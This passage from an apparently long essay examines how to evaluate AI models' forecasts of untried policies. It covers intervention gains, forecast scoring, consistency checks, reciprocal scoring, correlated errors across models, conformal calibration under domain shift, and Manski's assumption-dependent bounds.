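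Lee and colleagues have run two pilots with interventions. One switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. They report an "intervention gain", which was positive for all nine models in both pilots, at 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This sounds like evidence that the models can forecast the effects of a change, but the measure doesn't test that. It compares two forecasts by the same model, one made without knowing about the change and one made with it, and scores both against the altered game:

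gain = (forecast without the news − result)² − (forecast with the news − result)²

Suppose a model gives the Komi a 40% chance of passing 25 cities, and raises this to 60% given that they have become a republic. In the altered game they do pass 25, so the model's squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20. The gain would be the same if they also passed 25 in the original game, even though the new government would then have made no difference to the outcome and the model would have been wrong to predict one. A model that generally underestimates growth will therefore gain from any information that raises its forecast, while a model that correctly gives 90% in both cases will gain nothing.

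A proper test would compare the forecast difference with the actual difference between the two games. Since chance also affects how a game unfolds, each version would need many replays. Lee and colleagues leave repeated runs for future work and call the pilots demonstrations. The later Freeciv study continued each game 1,000 times, but for conditional forecasts, which are a different kind of forecast.

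As a placebo control, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 an "if" clause that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 without the clause. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. They infer that the model was responding to the intervention and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is a very bad score. Perhaps the altered games were harder to predict, in which case the model's forecasts could be poor and still be better than those it would have made without being told of the switch. A positive gain therefore doesn't guarantee the good forecast of the altered world that an official would want.

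### When growth breaks

A companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), used the same games to evaluate whole forecast distributions. It ranked 28 models by a general index of capability and by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of their forecasts. More capable models did better on forecasts for turn 90 (correlation of 0.67) but worse on forecasts for turn 270 (correlation of −0.42).

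The cause appears to be growth that speeds up and then stops. Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which a public-health intervention eventually cut transmission, and showed the models only the rising phase. More capable models again had worse scores (a correlation of −0.62). When the series grew in a straight line before falling, more capable models had better scores (0.61). The stronger models were better at spotting exponential growth and raised the top of their ranges to follow it, so those upper figures were far too high when the growth stopped.

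Yes-or-no questions can miss how far off a forecast is. Suppose two models both give a 70% chance of 100 cases, but the first gives a 30% chance of 1,000 cases and the second a 30% chance of 100,000. The result is 100. Both models gave a 30% chance of more than 500 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.09 on that question. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) here is 0.09 times the difference between a model's two case counts, so the first model scores 81 cases and the second 8,991, where lower is better.

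The same pattern appeared in real data on Covid-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues picked those cases because the growth did break, so they don't show how often this happens. But the pattern also appeared in American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, which they had not selected for severity. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for Covid-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

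This matters for policy because governments often act to stop something that is growing, such as an epidemic or inflation. An adviser who exaggerates how bad things will get without a policy will exaggerate the policy's benefits. However, the models forecasting the artificial epidemics had no information that an intervention was coming, so the experiment tested their baseline forecasts and not their forecasts of the intervention's effect. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model tested, and newer models may behave differently.

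"Worse" here refers to the CRPS, and the coverage results are more complicated. For the four quantities in the game that can collapse, 39% of results at turn 270 were above the models' stated 90th percentile, where 10% should have been. More capable models came closer to 10% because they had raised the tops of their ranges, but this worsened their CRPS in the many games where growth stopped. At the low end, coverage was worst for the treasury. By turns 240 to 270, about half of the treasury results fell below the stated 10th percentile, so intervals meant to contain 80% of results contained at most about half.

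### Answers that contradict each other

An examiner can also test an AI model on the actual policy question, without any outcome, by asking it several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. If they aren't, someone could place a set of bets against the model that makes money whatever happens.

Suppose a model gives the training voucher a 30% chance of passing. If it passes, the model says, there is a 60% chance that course enrolment will rise by a tenth. Asked separately, it gives a 10% chance that the voucher will pass and enrolment will rise by that much. The last figure should be 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. A trader who can bet at the model's odds makes three bets:

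| Trader's bet | Passes, enrolment rises | Passes, enrolment doesn't | Doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $10 for a ticket worth $100 if both happen | +$90 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Sells for $60 a ticket worth $100 if enrolment rises, refunded if the voucher fails | −$40 | +$60 | $0 |
| Sells for $18 a ticket worth $60 if the voucher passes | −$42 | −$42 | +$18 |
| Total | +$8 | +$8 | +$8 |

The guaranteed $8 measures how badly the three answers conflict, and an examiner can calculate it immediately, without anyone placing the bets. The examiner can check estimates of effects in a similar way. If a model predicts that the voucher would raise men's earnings by $300 and women's by $500, and half of those eligible are men, it should predict an average increase of $400 for the whole eligible group.

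In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models against ten such rules. They counted a violation when a model's answers conflicted at least as much as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, committed violations on more than half of the pairs of opposite questions.

They then compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores, on questions from prediction sites and on questions generated from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate:

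| Rule | Prediction sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as each, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule in the voucher example, about conditional probabilities, was the most informative by this measure on the prediction-site questions and among the best on the news questions. But consistency checks may not reveal much about accuracy that an examiner wouldn't already know, because better models tend to be better at most things. The models' error rates on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, only a little lower than those for the ten rules together. Another of the paper's measures of inconsistency had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. All of these correlations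 are rough because there were so few models.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to fit together better. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on the other rules or more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks without any information about the events. For example, one that answers 50% to every question will always be consistent about an event and its opposite, and about two wordings of the same question.

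Consistency checks cannot detect some errors, no matter how many checks an examiner runs. If the voucher's true effects were $100 for men and $167 for women, the forecasts of $300 and $500 would be about three times too high, and so would the forecast of $400 for everyone. The forecasts would still be consistent, because tripling every effect also triples the average. GPT-4 exaggerated effects when it simulated survey experiments, and consistency checks on averages could not have found that error. They also cannot detect overconfidence. A model that confidently forecasts an effect between $390 and $410 can give consistent probabilities that are all wrong.

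### Paying forecasters to agree

Another approach is to score forecasters against each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully and reach roughly the right answer does best by doing the same.

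Forecasters under this scheme can also settle on a bad answer. In one of the paper's examples, three people predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could win by doing serious modelling and all saying 500 million, but they could also win by all saying zero without doing any research. Karger and colleagues show that this shortcut stops working if everybody knows that at least one forecaster will do the research, and expects anyone else who does it to reach the same answer.

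A forecaster may also hold back information that the other team won't have, such as an article in an obscure language. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did get answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They were randomly assigned to compete for prizes for accuracy, to compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a lottery that ignored their forecasts. The first two groups' central forecasts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group's. So on questions like these, offering prizes for matching good forecasters worked about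 as well as offering prizes for accuracy.

The experiment doesn't show whether the method produces calibrated ranges. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, and Karger and colleagues scored these by adding up the squared distance from each percentile to the result. A forecaster does best on that measure by giving the same number five times, even when uncertain about the result.

In the summer of 2020, researchers used reciprocal scoring to study Covid-19 policies. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next, and how many would die under 11 policies and two combinations of them, such as a national mask mandate or closing schools. They were told to assume that each policy began immediately with all else equal, so the forecasts were about each policy's causal effect. The teams ranked the policies in much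 the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000.

Some of the forecasters' ranking fits later research. For example, later studies also found bans on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders work. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

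The baseline forecasts can be compared with actual deaths. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but there had already been 317,000 deaths by the end of September. Forecasters who matched each other on 2021 would have earned good reciprocal scores for a number that was almost two-thirds too low. They could also have earned good scores for wrong estimates of the policies' effects, which can never be checked against a death count.

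### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn the idea into a kind of market. People state a probability one after another, and each can see the earlier forecasts. After every forecast there is some chance that the market closes. It then pays nearly everyone according to how close they were to the final forecast. If that forecast is r, someone who said p receives

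r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

plus a constant. This is highest when p equals r. With a final forecast of 70%, saying 70% earns −0.61 and saying 90% earns −0.76.

The argument for honesty is that the last forecaster knows everything the earlier ones revealed, and something more. If I believe the chance is 60%, new information might move the final forecast up or down, but I should expect it to average 60%, so 60% is the best forecast for me to report.

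Scoring forecasts against later forecasts works only if the later forecasters learn more about the policy, and not just more about what people think of it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls an ordinary prediction market settled at its own final price "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so its success is no evidence that people would trade honestly without that expectation.

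### When AI models agree

An official can put the same question to ten AI models in a minute and see whether they agree. But in Karger and colleagues' mathematical model of reciprocal scoring, each forecaster gets an independent clue that is right on average. If all the AI models learned from the same flawed studies, their clues are wrong in the same direction, and the scheme rewards them for converging on the wrong answer. Copies of one model can match each other without researching the question. A model that found a study the others had missed would score better by ignoring it.

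Suppose five models forecast the voucher's effect. Each has an error of its own with a standard deviation of $300, and they all share another with a standard deviation of $400. Averaging reduces only the first kind:

| | One model | Average of 5 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | $500 | $422 | $401 |
| 80% interval based on how much the models differ | | ± $172 | ± $38 |
| Share of true effects inside it | | 32% | 8% |

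An official who treats the models as independent will become more confident with every one consulted, while the forecast hardly improves.

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasters share no bias. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people and calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro measures error as the gap between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters' answers to pure coin flips vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.92 simply because neither could foresee the flips. Better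 evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 points. Averaging their forecasts leaves an overestimate of 11 points.

Factual questions avoid this problem, since their answers aren't a matter of chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

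p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 3.25% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 in the written answers of 15 open-weight models. In their data, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

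They also tested how many of these shared errors a consistency check can catch. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models accept both claims, they share an error that can be detected without knowing the right answer. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. The more consistent the models are, the more of their shared errors take this second form. Two models can therefore pass both the agreement check and the consistency check and still be wrong.

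Choosing models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing different model families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way.

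Diversity does improve forecasts of events. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so the best combinations included models like Grok 4 that were accurate but differed from the rest. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned to combine models gave more weight to those with independent errors, and each model's accuracy had little effect on its weight. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) recommends giving each model different evidence, because models that read the same pages tend to make the same mistakes. An official could do this for the voucher by giving one model the German study, another the Swiss trial and a third the American evaluations. Different evidence would not remove errors that the models had all learned in training.

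These methods need outcomes to identify which models make independent errors. For an unenacted policy, only disagreement between models is informative on its own. If one model forecasts a gain of $200 and another forecasts $1,000, at least one of them is wrong by $400 or more. If both forecast $400, their error could be any size.

An examiner could use randomised trials to measure the error that two models share. Both models would forecast the same trials, and the examiner would multiply their errors on each trial and average the products. Each trial's sampling error affects both models' errors, so the examiner would then subtract the variance of that sampling error. The result is the variance of the shared error. Several of the models in Vivalt's study forecast the same 2026 trials, so most of the data for this calculation already exist.

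## Does calibration on tested policies carry over to policies nobody has tried?

Randomised trials can show how large an AI model's forecasting errors are and how much of that error other models share. An official who uses those figures to judge a forecast about an unenacted policy assumes that the model's error on the new policy will be like its errors on the tested ones. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so someone who saw all the model's errors in a shuffled list could not guess which one came from the new policy.

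### What past errors guarantee

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into intervals. Suppose a forecaster has predicted the effects of 19 training schemes, the effects have since been measured, and the errors are ranked by absolute size. If the next scheme is exchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 16 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 16th smallest past error. If that error was $1,100, the forecast plus or minus $1,100 is an 80% interval. With n past cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the analyst uses the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

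If tested and untried policies are exchangeable, calibration on the tested ones carries over to the untried ones. This argument doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve or depend on how the forecaster works, so it suits AI models well. Without exchangeability, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if errors follow a bell curve and are typically twice as large for untried policies as for tested ones, intervals built for 80% coverage will contain only about 48% of the true effects of untried policies.

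Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, prove a limit on how far coverage can fall when a model is calibrated on one kind of question and tested on another. Coverage is how often the model's set of answers includes the right one. The limit depends on how much the distribution of errors differs between the two kinds of question, not on how different the questions look. A forecaster whose errors are distributed the same way for tax credits and training schemes could therefore use one to calibrate the other. In practice, errors often differ. Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 pairs of 17 subjects. They aimed for 90% coverage. Every model fell well below that on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

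An analyst who knows how the untested policies differ from the tested ones can *reweight* the tested ones to match. Suppose 80 of 100 tested programmes were small pilots and 20 were national, but 80% of the untested proposals are national. The forecast error for each pilot gets a weight of 0.25, because pilots are a quarter as common among the proposals, and the error for each national programme gets a weight of 4. Reweighting makes the calibration estimate less precise, because the effective number of cases, (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 100 to about 31.

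Reweighting also requires overlap between the tested programmes and the proposals. If none of the tested programmes was national, no weights can make them resemble national proposals, and the only interval with guaranteed coverage includes every possible effect. Lin and colleagues avoid such useless intervals by capping the weight of the new case. The cap raised coverage most where the ordinary method had fallen furthest short, but it gives up the full coverage guarantee.

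A harder problem is that the data may omit important differences. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied 25 hypotheses from psychology and related fields that many laboratories had tested with the same procedures, in 680 studies at 65 sites. They used each site's result to predict the others'. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the results contained fewer when they ignored differences between sites. Adjusting for participants' age, education, politics and similar characteristics did not fix this, and sometimes lowered coverage further because it understated the remaining uncertainty. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work trials in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

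Jin and colleagues did find a use for the recorded differences. They put recorded and unrecorded differences on a common scale and found that sites that differed more in their recorded characteristics also tended to differ more for unrecorded reasons, and that the unrecorded difference was usually smaller. Intervals based on this pattern kept their coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. But they limit the finding to careful replications, where differences arise from many small accidents. A government that changes who can join a programme makes a large, deliberate change.

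### How untried policies differ from tested ones

The same programme can have different effects in different places. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found large variation among the results of development programmes. Vivalt later used the same collection of studies to predict each study's result from others on the same programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD, but the root mean squared error was 0.31 SD. If the errors followed a bell curve with that root mean squared error, the median would be about 0.21 SD, so a few very large errors account for most of the total. Rachael Meager's work on microcredit gives intervals for the effect in a new place, but Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, point out that these intervals rely on an assumed shape for the distribution of effects.

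Wide intervals are enough only if the new place is equally likely to do better or worse than the old ones, which is often not the case. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott 2015) examined 111 randomised trials of Opower's energy-saving programme, covering 8.6 million American households. Predictions based on the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even after adjusting for detailed household data. According to the World Bank, an earlier version of the study had data on 512,000 households at those ten sites, so small samples were not the problem. Electricity companies in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Training programmes may have a similar problem. Chetty and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of roughly 5,000 American programmes have had a randomised trial,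 and the ones that agree to a trial may be unusually well run.

Effects also tend to shrink as programmes grow. Opower's partners started with households that used a lot of electricity, so savings per household fell as the programme expanded. In Vivalt's 2020 study, government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after adjusting for the number of participants. A forecaster who is well calibrated on academics' trials could therefore be consistently too optimistic about national schemes.

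A trial can measure the wrong quantity for a national policy. Suppose 40% of job seekers would find work without a programme. The programme enrols half of them, and 43% of that half find work, but only 37% of the others do, because the number of jobs has not changed. An ordinary trial would report a gain of 6 percentage points, although total employment is the same. An AI model that forecast 6 points would get a perfect score, but a minister who took that forecast as the national effect would overestimate it by 6 points.

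Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed an experiment in France to detect such losses. In each of 235 local labour markets, they offered help finding a job to a randomly chosen share (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) of young, educated job seekers. They could then compare people without help in the treated markets with people in markets where nobody got help. After eight months, job seekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains faded, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of people without help, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit.

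Finally, policies that never pass may be larger or more unusual than those that do, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. For example, Congress rejected the full repeal of the Affordable Care Act but later repealed one part of it, which was expected to have less than half the effect. Size matters for calibration if errors grow with the effect. A forecaster who typically misses by half the effect will be off by $250 on schemes that raise earnings by $500, but by $1,500 on a proposal that would raise them by $3,000. Intervals calibrated in dollars on the small schemes would be far too narrow for the large proposal. Calibrating in percentages would fix this only if errors are proportional to effects.

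### From one region to another

The ministry in the invented training example estimated that a scheme raised yearly earnings by $1,500. After allowing for sampling error and bias, the standard error was $566. Now suppose a region that has never had the scheme asks what it would gain. Treat $1,500 as an estimate of the average effect in the regions that ran the scheme, and suppose that the true effects in individual regions vary around their average with a standard deviation of $600. A *random-effects prediction interval* for the new region combines the two sources of error:

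estimate ± z × √(s² + d²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimated average, d is the standard deviation between regions, and z is 1.28 as before. The combined standard error is √(566² + 600²), or about $825, so the interval runs from about $440 to $2,560. If the $1,500 came from only one region, that region would also differ from the average, so the 600² would count twice and the interval would widen to about $190 to $2,810.

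The ministry also wants to know how much of the gain comes at other workers' expense. It has no measurements, so it assumes a share between none and half. The lowest net gain is half of $440, and the highest is the full $2,560:

| What the ministry allows for | Range for the gain per participant |
|---|---|
| Sampling error and bias | $775 to $2,225 |
| Differences between regions as well | $440 to $2,560 |
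| Up to half of the gain taken from others as well | $220 to $2,560 |

The range from $440 to $2,560 is a probability statement that depends on two exchangeability assumptions. The bias in this estimate must resemble the biases the ministry measured with its trials, and the new region must resemble the old ones. *Causally-Interpretable Random-Effects Meta-Analysis* (2023) states the second assumption explicitly for trials: a new trial's results must differ from earlier results as those differed from each other. The $600 is also uncertain, especially if only a few regions ran the scheme. With $300 instead, the range would be about $680 to $2,320, and with $900 it would be about $140 to $2,860.

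The ministry assumed the limits of none and half rather than estimating them from similar schemes. If the true share is between those limits, the final range has at least an 80% chance of containing the net gain. That guarantee fails if the share can be higher, as the French result suggests it can. If others could lose as much as participants gain, the range would have to start at zero.

### Leaving out a whole policy area

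Researchers can test whether calibration carries over by using policies whose effects are known. They sort trials into areas such as job training, health and schooling, set one area aside, and use the others to decide how much to widen an AI model's intervals. They then measure coverage, the share of results in the excluded area that fall inside the widened intervals, and repeat this for every area. For comparison, they run the same test with randomly chosen trials set aside instead. If coverage is 80% for random trials but 66% for whole areas, moving to an unfamiliar area lowers coverage by 14 percentage points.

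The precision of this test depends mainly on the number of areas. If an eleventh area is exchangeable with the ten already tested, its coverage is equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks. It therefore has a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%, of falling between the lowest and highest coverage of the other ten. If those were 55% and 90%, the examiner could say little more about the next area than that its coverage will probably fall between them. Vivalt's 36 papers on recent trials would be too few to fill ten areas.

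The examiner's definition of an area also affects what the test measures. Andrews and colleagues explain that treating each site as a separate area tests how well a model predicts more sites like those, including some from studies it has already seen. Treating each study as an area tests how well it predicts new studies. To test how well it predicts new kinds of policy, the examiner would have to leave out every trial of a given kind.

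Andrews and colleagues tested how well models predict the sure amount of money people said they would accept instead of a gamble, using data from 44 groups of people. When models were trained and tested within the same group, flexible machine-learning methods beat standard economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The researchers then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted to the second group. An 81% interval for this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a machine-learning method.

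The machine-learning methods did worse mainly because the gambles changed. In data from 30 countries where nearly everyone saw the same gambles, the intervals for the models' errors were almost identical. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, an economic model and a decision tree are trained only on the fact that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. The economic model can use this to estimate people's dislike of risk, and predicts that they would value a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10 at about $10.80. The decision tree still predicts $3. Similarly, a model that forecasts policy effects could do well when a familiar programme moves to a new country but badly when the programme itself is new. Language models are trained on much more information than a random forest, though, so they may not fail in the same way.

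Andrews and colleagues also calculate how much the guarantee weakens if the new group comes from a different distribution. Suppose no kind of group is more than twice as common, or less than half as common, among new groups as among old ones. Their formula implies that the guaranteed coverage falls from 81% to 70%, even if the analyst knows the right weights. If the limit is a factor of three instead of two, the guaranteed coverage falls to 54%.

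AI researchers have tested parts of this question. Batistoni and colleagues trained small models on other vaccination studies and used them to predict the effects in the Swedish trial. The models' typical errors were 8.0 to 19.1 percentage points, far larger than the error from forecasting no effect.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would improve the training of small AI models. They gave it 244 results from four training setups and tested it on 71 changes in a fifth, repeating this for each of the five. Seeing results from other setups raised the average rank correlation between forecast and actual gains from 0.63 to 0.73. But it reduced the average size of the errors by only 7%, and in one setup the errors grew. The results from other setups were therefore more useful for choosing which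 changes to try than for predicting how much they would help.

One of their cases shows how results from elsewhere can mislead. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of a training algorithm called Muon would help in one setup because similar changes had mostly helped in other setups. The variant did harm because that setup already used Muon. Claude predicted the harm almost exactly without seeing the results from the other setups. Similarly, a job-training subsidy could work well in countries that had none but add nothing in a country that already has one.

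How well a model forecasts may also depend on whether the treatment or the outcome is new. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that trained models carried over better to new treatments than to new outcomes. If this holds for policies, a model that has learned how job training affects earnings might forecast the effect of a new kind of course on earnings fairly well, but do worse at forecasting the effect of familiar courses on crime. The test was easier than a policy forecast, since the treatments and outcomes came from studies the model had already seen in part.

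These studies tested the accuracy of predictions, not the coverage of intervals, but there is some evidence on calibration from other fields. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that the calibration of AI forecasts differs between subjects such as politics and entertainment. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a correction to models' confidence learned on a standard set of maths problems improved calibration on a harder set, but one learned on the harder set generally made calibration on the standard set worse. Similarly, an examiner who widens a model's intervals using health trials could make its forecasts about training less well calibrated. Correcting each field separately would avoid this, but *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) points out that the method needs representative past outcomes from each field.

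Even excellent results on tested policies would not prove that calibration carries over to untried ones. If the examiner had predicted the effect at each of Opower's first ten sites from the other nine, the predictions might have looked very good, because the sites shared the same favourable conditions. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about estimates from non-randomised data. Trials can show that such estimates are biased, but cannot in general show that they are right without further assumptions, such as how smoothly the bias changes from one kind of person to another. Similarly, when whole areas are left out, poor coverage would be strong evidence against relying on the model's intervals in new areas, but good coverage would not rule out that untried policies differ in some way that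 the tested ones never did.

### How much carries over for each kind of untried policy

The evidence is strongest for a policy that other places have enacted. If many have evaluated it, their results show how much its effect varies, and an analyst can calculate a prediction interval for the next place. For the $1,500 training voucher, the German scheme and the Swiss trial don't provide enough results to estimate that variation. A forecaster would have to use an estimate from other training programmes and assume that the effects of vouchers vary about as much. The Opower results are also a reason to expect a somewhat smaller effect than the early adopters achieved.

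When a policy has been tried only at small scale, a well-calibrated AI model can forecast its effect on a participant when most people don't receive it. But the model's record on ordinary trials doesn't show that it can forecast the effect of giving the policy to everyone. A larger experiment that varied the share of people with vouchers from town to town, as the French one did, could measure some of the effects on course fees and other workers' wages. Without such an experiment, the ministry has to assume limits on the size of those effects.

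For a policy enacted in part, calibration can carry over to the people and activities that the existing version covers. But data on students using the new American grants for short courses can't be reweighted to represent mid-career engineers taking a two-year evening course. Calibration can also fail when the old and new policies overlap. In Boston, most families' first choices under the new school plan had already been available under the old one, but Pathak and Shi's intervals were still too narrow, mainly because they misjudged who would apply.

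A voucher that paid every adult's wages for a year of retraining has no close precedent, so the errors on existing programmes are a poor guide. Andrews and colleagues suggest treating each forecasting attempt as a single case, made up of a prediction before a reform and the result that followed. These attempts might be exchangeable, even though data from before and after a reform are unlikely to be. If they are, the conformal argument needs as few as four past attempts for an 80% interval, because the miss on a fifth has only a 1 in 5 chance of being the largest. The forecasts for San Francisco's railway, Mexico's school subsidy and Boston's school plan could be among those attempts. But governments were willing to adopt each of those reforms, and economists remember some of them because the forecasts did well. It would be hard to argue that a forecast for the year-long voucher is exchangeable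 with them.

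## How should an AI adviser report its uncertainty?

Much of the uncertainty about an untried policy comes from assumptions that no data can test, such as how much of a training scheme's benefit comes at other workers' expense. Policy analysts often pick one such assumption and publish only the figure they calculate from it, a practice the economist Charles Manski calls *incredible certitude*.

The main example in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) is the CBO's March 2010 estimate that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The CBO gave no range for that figure, but gave only a "broad range" for the following decade. Manski points out that the first ten years must have been uncertain too. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, changed some of the assumptions and calculated that the legislation would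 instead raise deficits by $562 billion, a difference of $700 billion, and he gave no range either.

### Bounds that depend on assumptions

Manski's alternative is to start with very weak assumptions, report every effect they allow, and then show how the range narrows as the assumptions get stronger. Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, do this for American death penalty laws. After a Supreme Court ruling, no state had a valid death penalty in 1975. By 1977, 32 states with 70% of the population had one again. These were the homicides per 100,000 people:

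| | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States with the death penalty in 1977 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Other states | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Comparing the first group's homicide rate before and after gives an effect of −0.6, which is right if nothing else changed over time. Comparing the two groups in 1977 gives +2.8, which is right if their rates would otherwise have been the same. Comparing their changes over time gives +0.5, which is right if their rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

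Now suppose an analyst assumes only that average homicide rates under the policy a group of states didn't have would have been between 0 and 35. (The highest rate in any state in either year was 32.8.) If every state had had the death penalty in 1977, the rate would have been 9.7 for 70% of the population and somewhere from 0 to 35 for the rest. The national rate would then have been between 0.7 × 9.7 = 6.8 and 6.8 + 0.3 × 35 = 17.3. By the same reasoning, the national rate without any death penalty would have been between 2.1 and 26.6. The effect could therefore be anything from −19.8 to +15.2. Each row of the next table adds an assumption to the rows above it or tightens one:

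| Assumption | Possible effect on homicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Unobserved rates were between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to 15.2 |
| The effect was the same in 1975 and 1977 | −9.6 to 15.2 |
| Other causes changed the national rate by between −5 and +3 | −5.8 to 12.7 |
| Other causes did not change the national rate | −2.8 to 7.7 |
| Unobserved rates were between 2 and 15 | −2.2 to 1.7 |

Even the last range doesn't reveal whether the laws increased or reduced homicide.

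The year 1975 most resembles the case of an unenacted policy. There was no death penalty anywhere that year, so the data contained no information about homicide with the death penalty in place. The range for 1975 alone was 35 points wide, as wide as the first assumption allowed. For a policy that no place has adopted, an analyst can narrow the range only with further assumptions or evidence about other policies.

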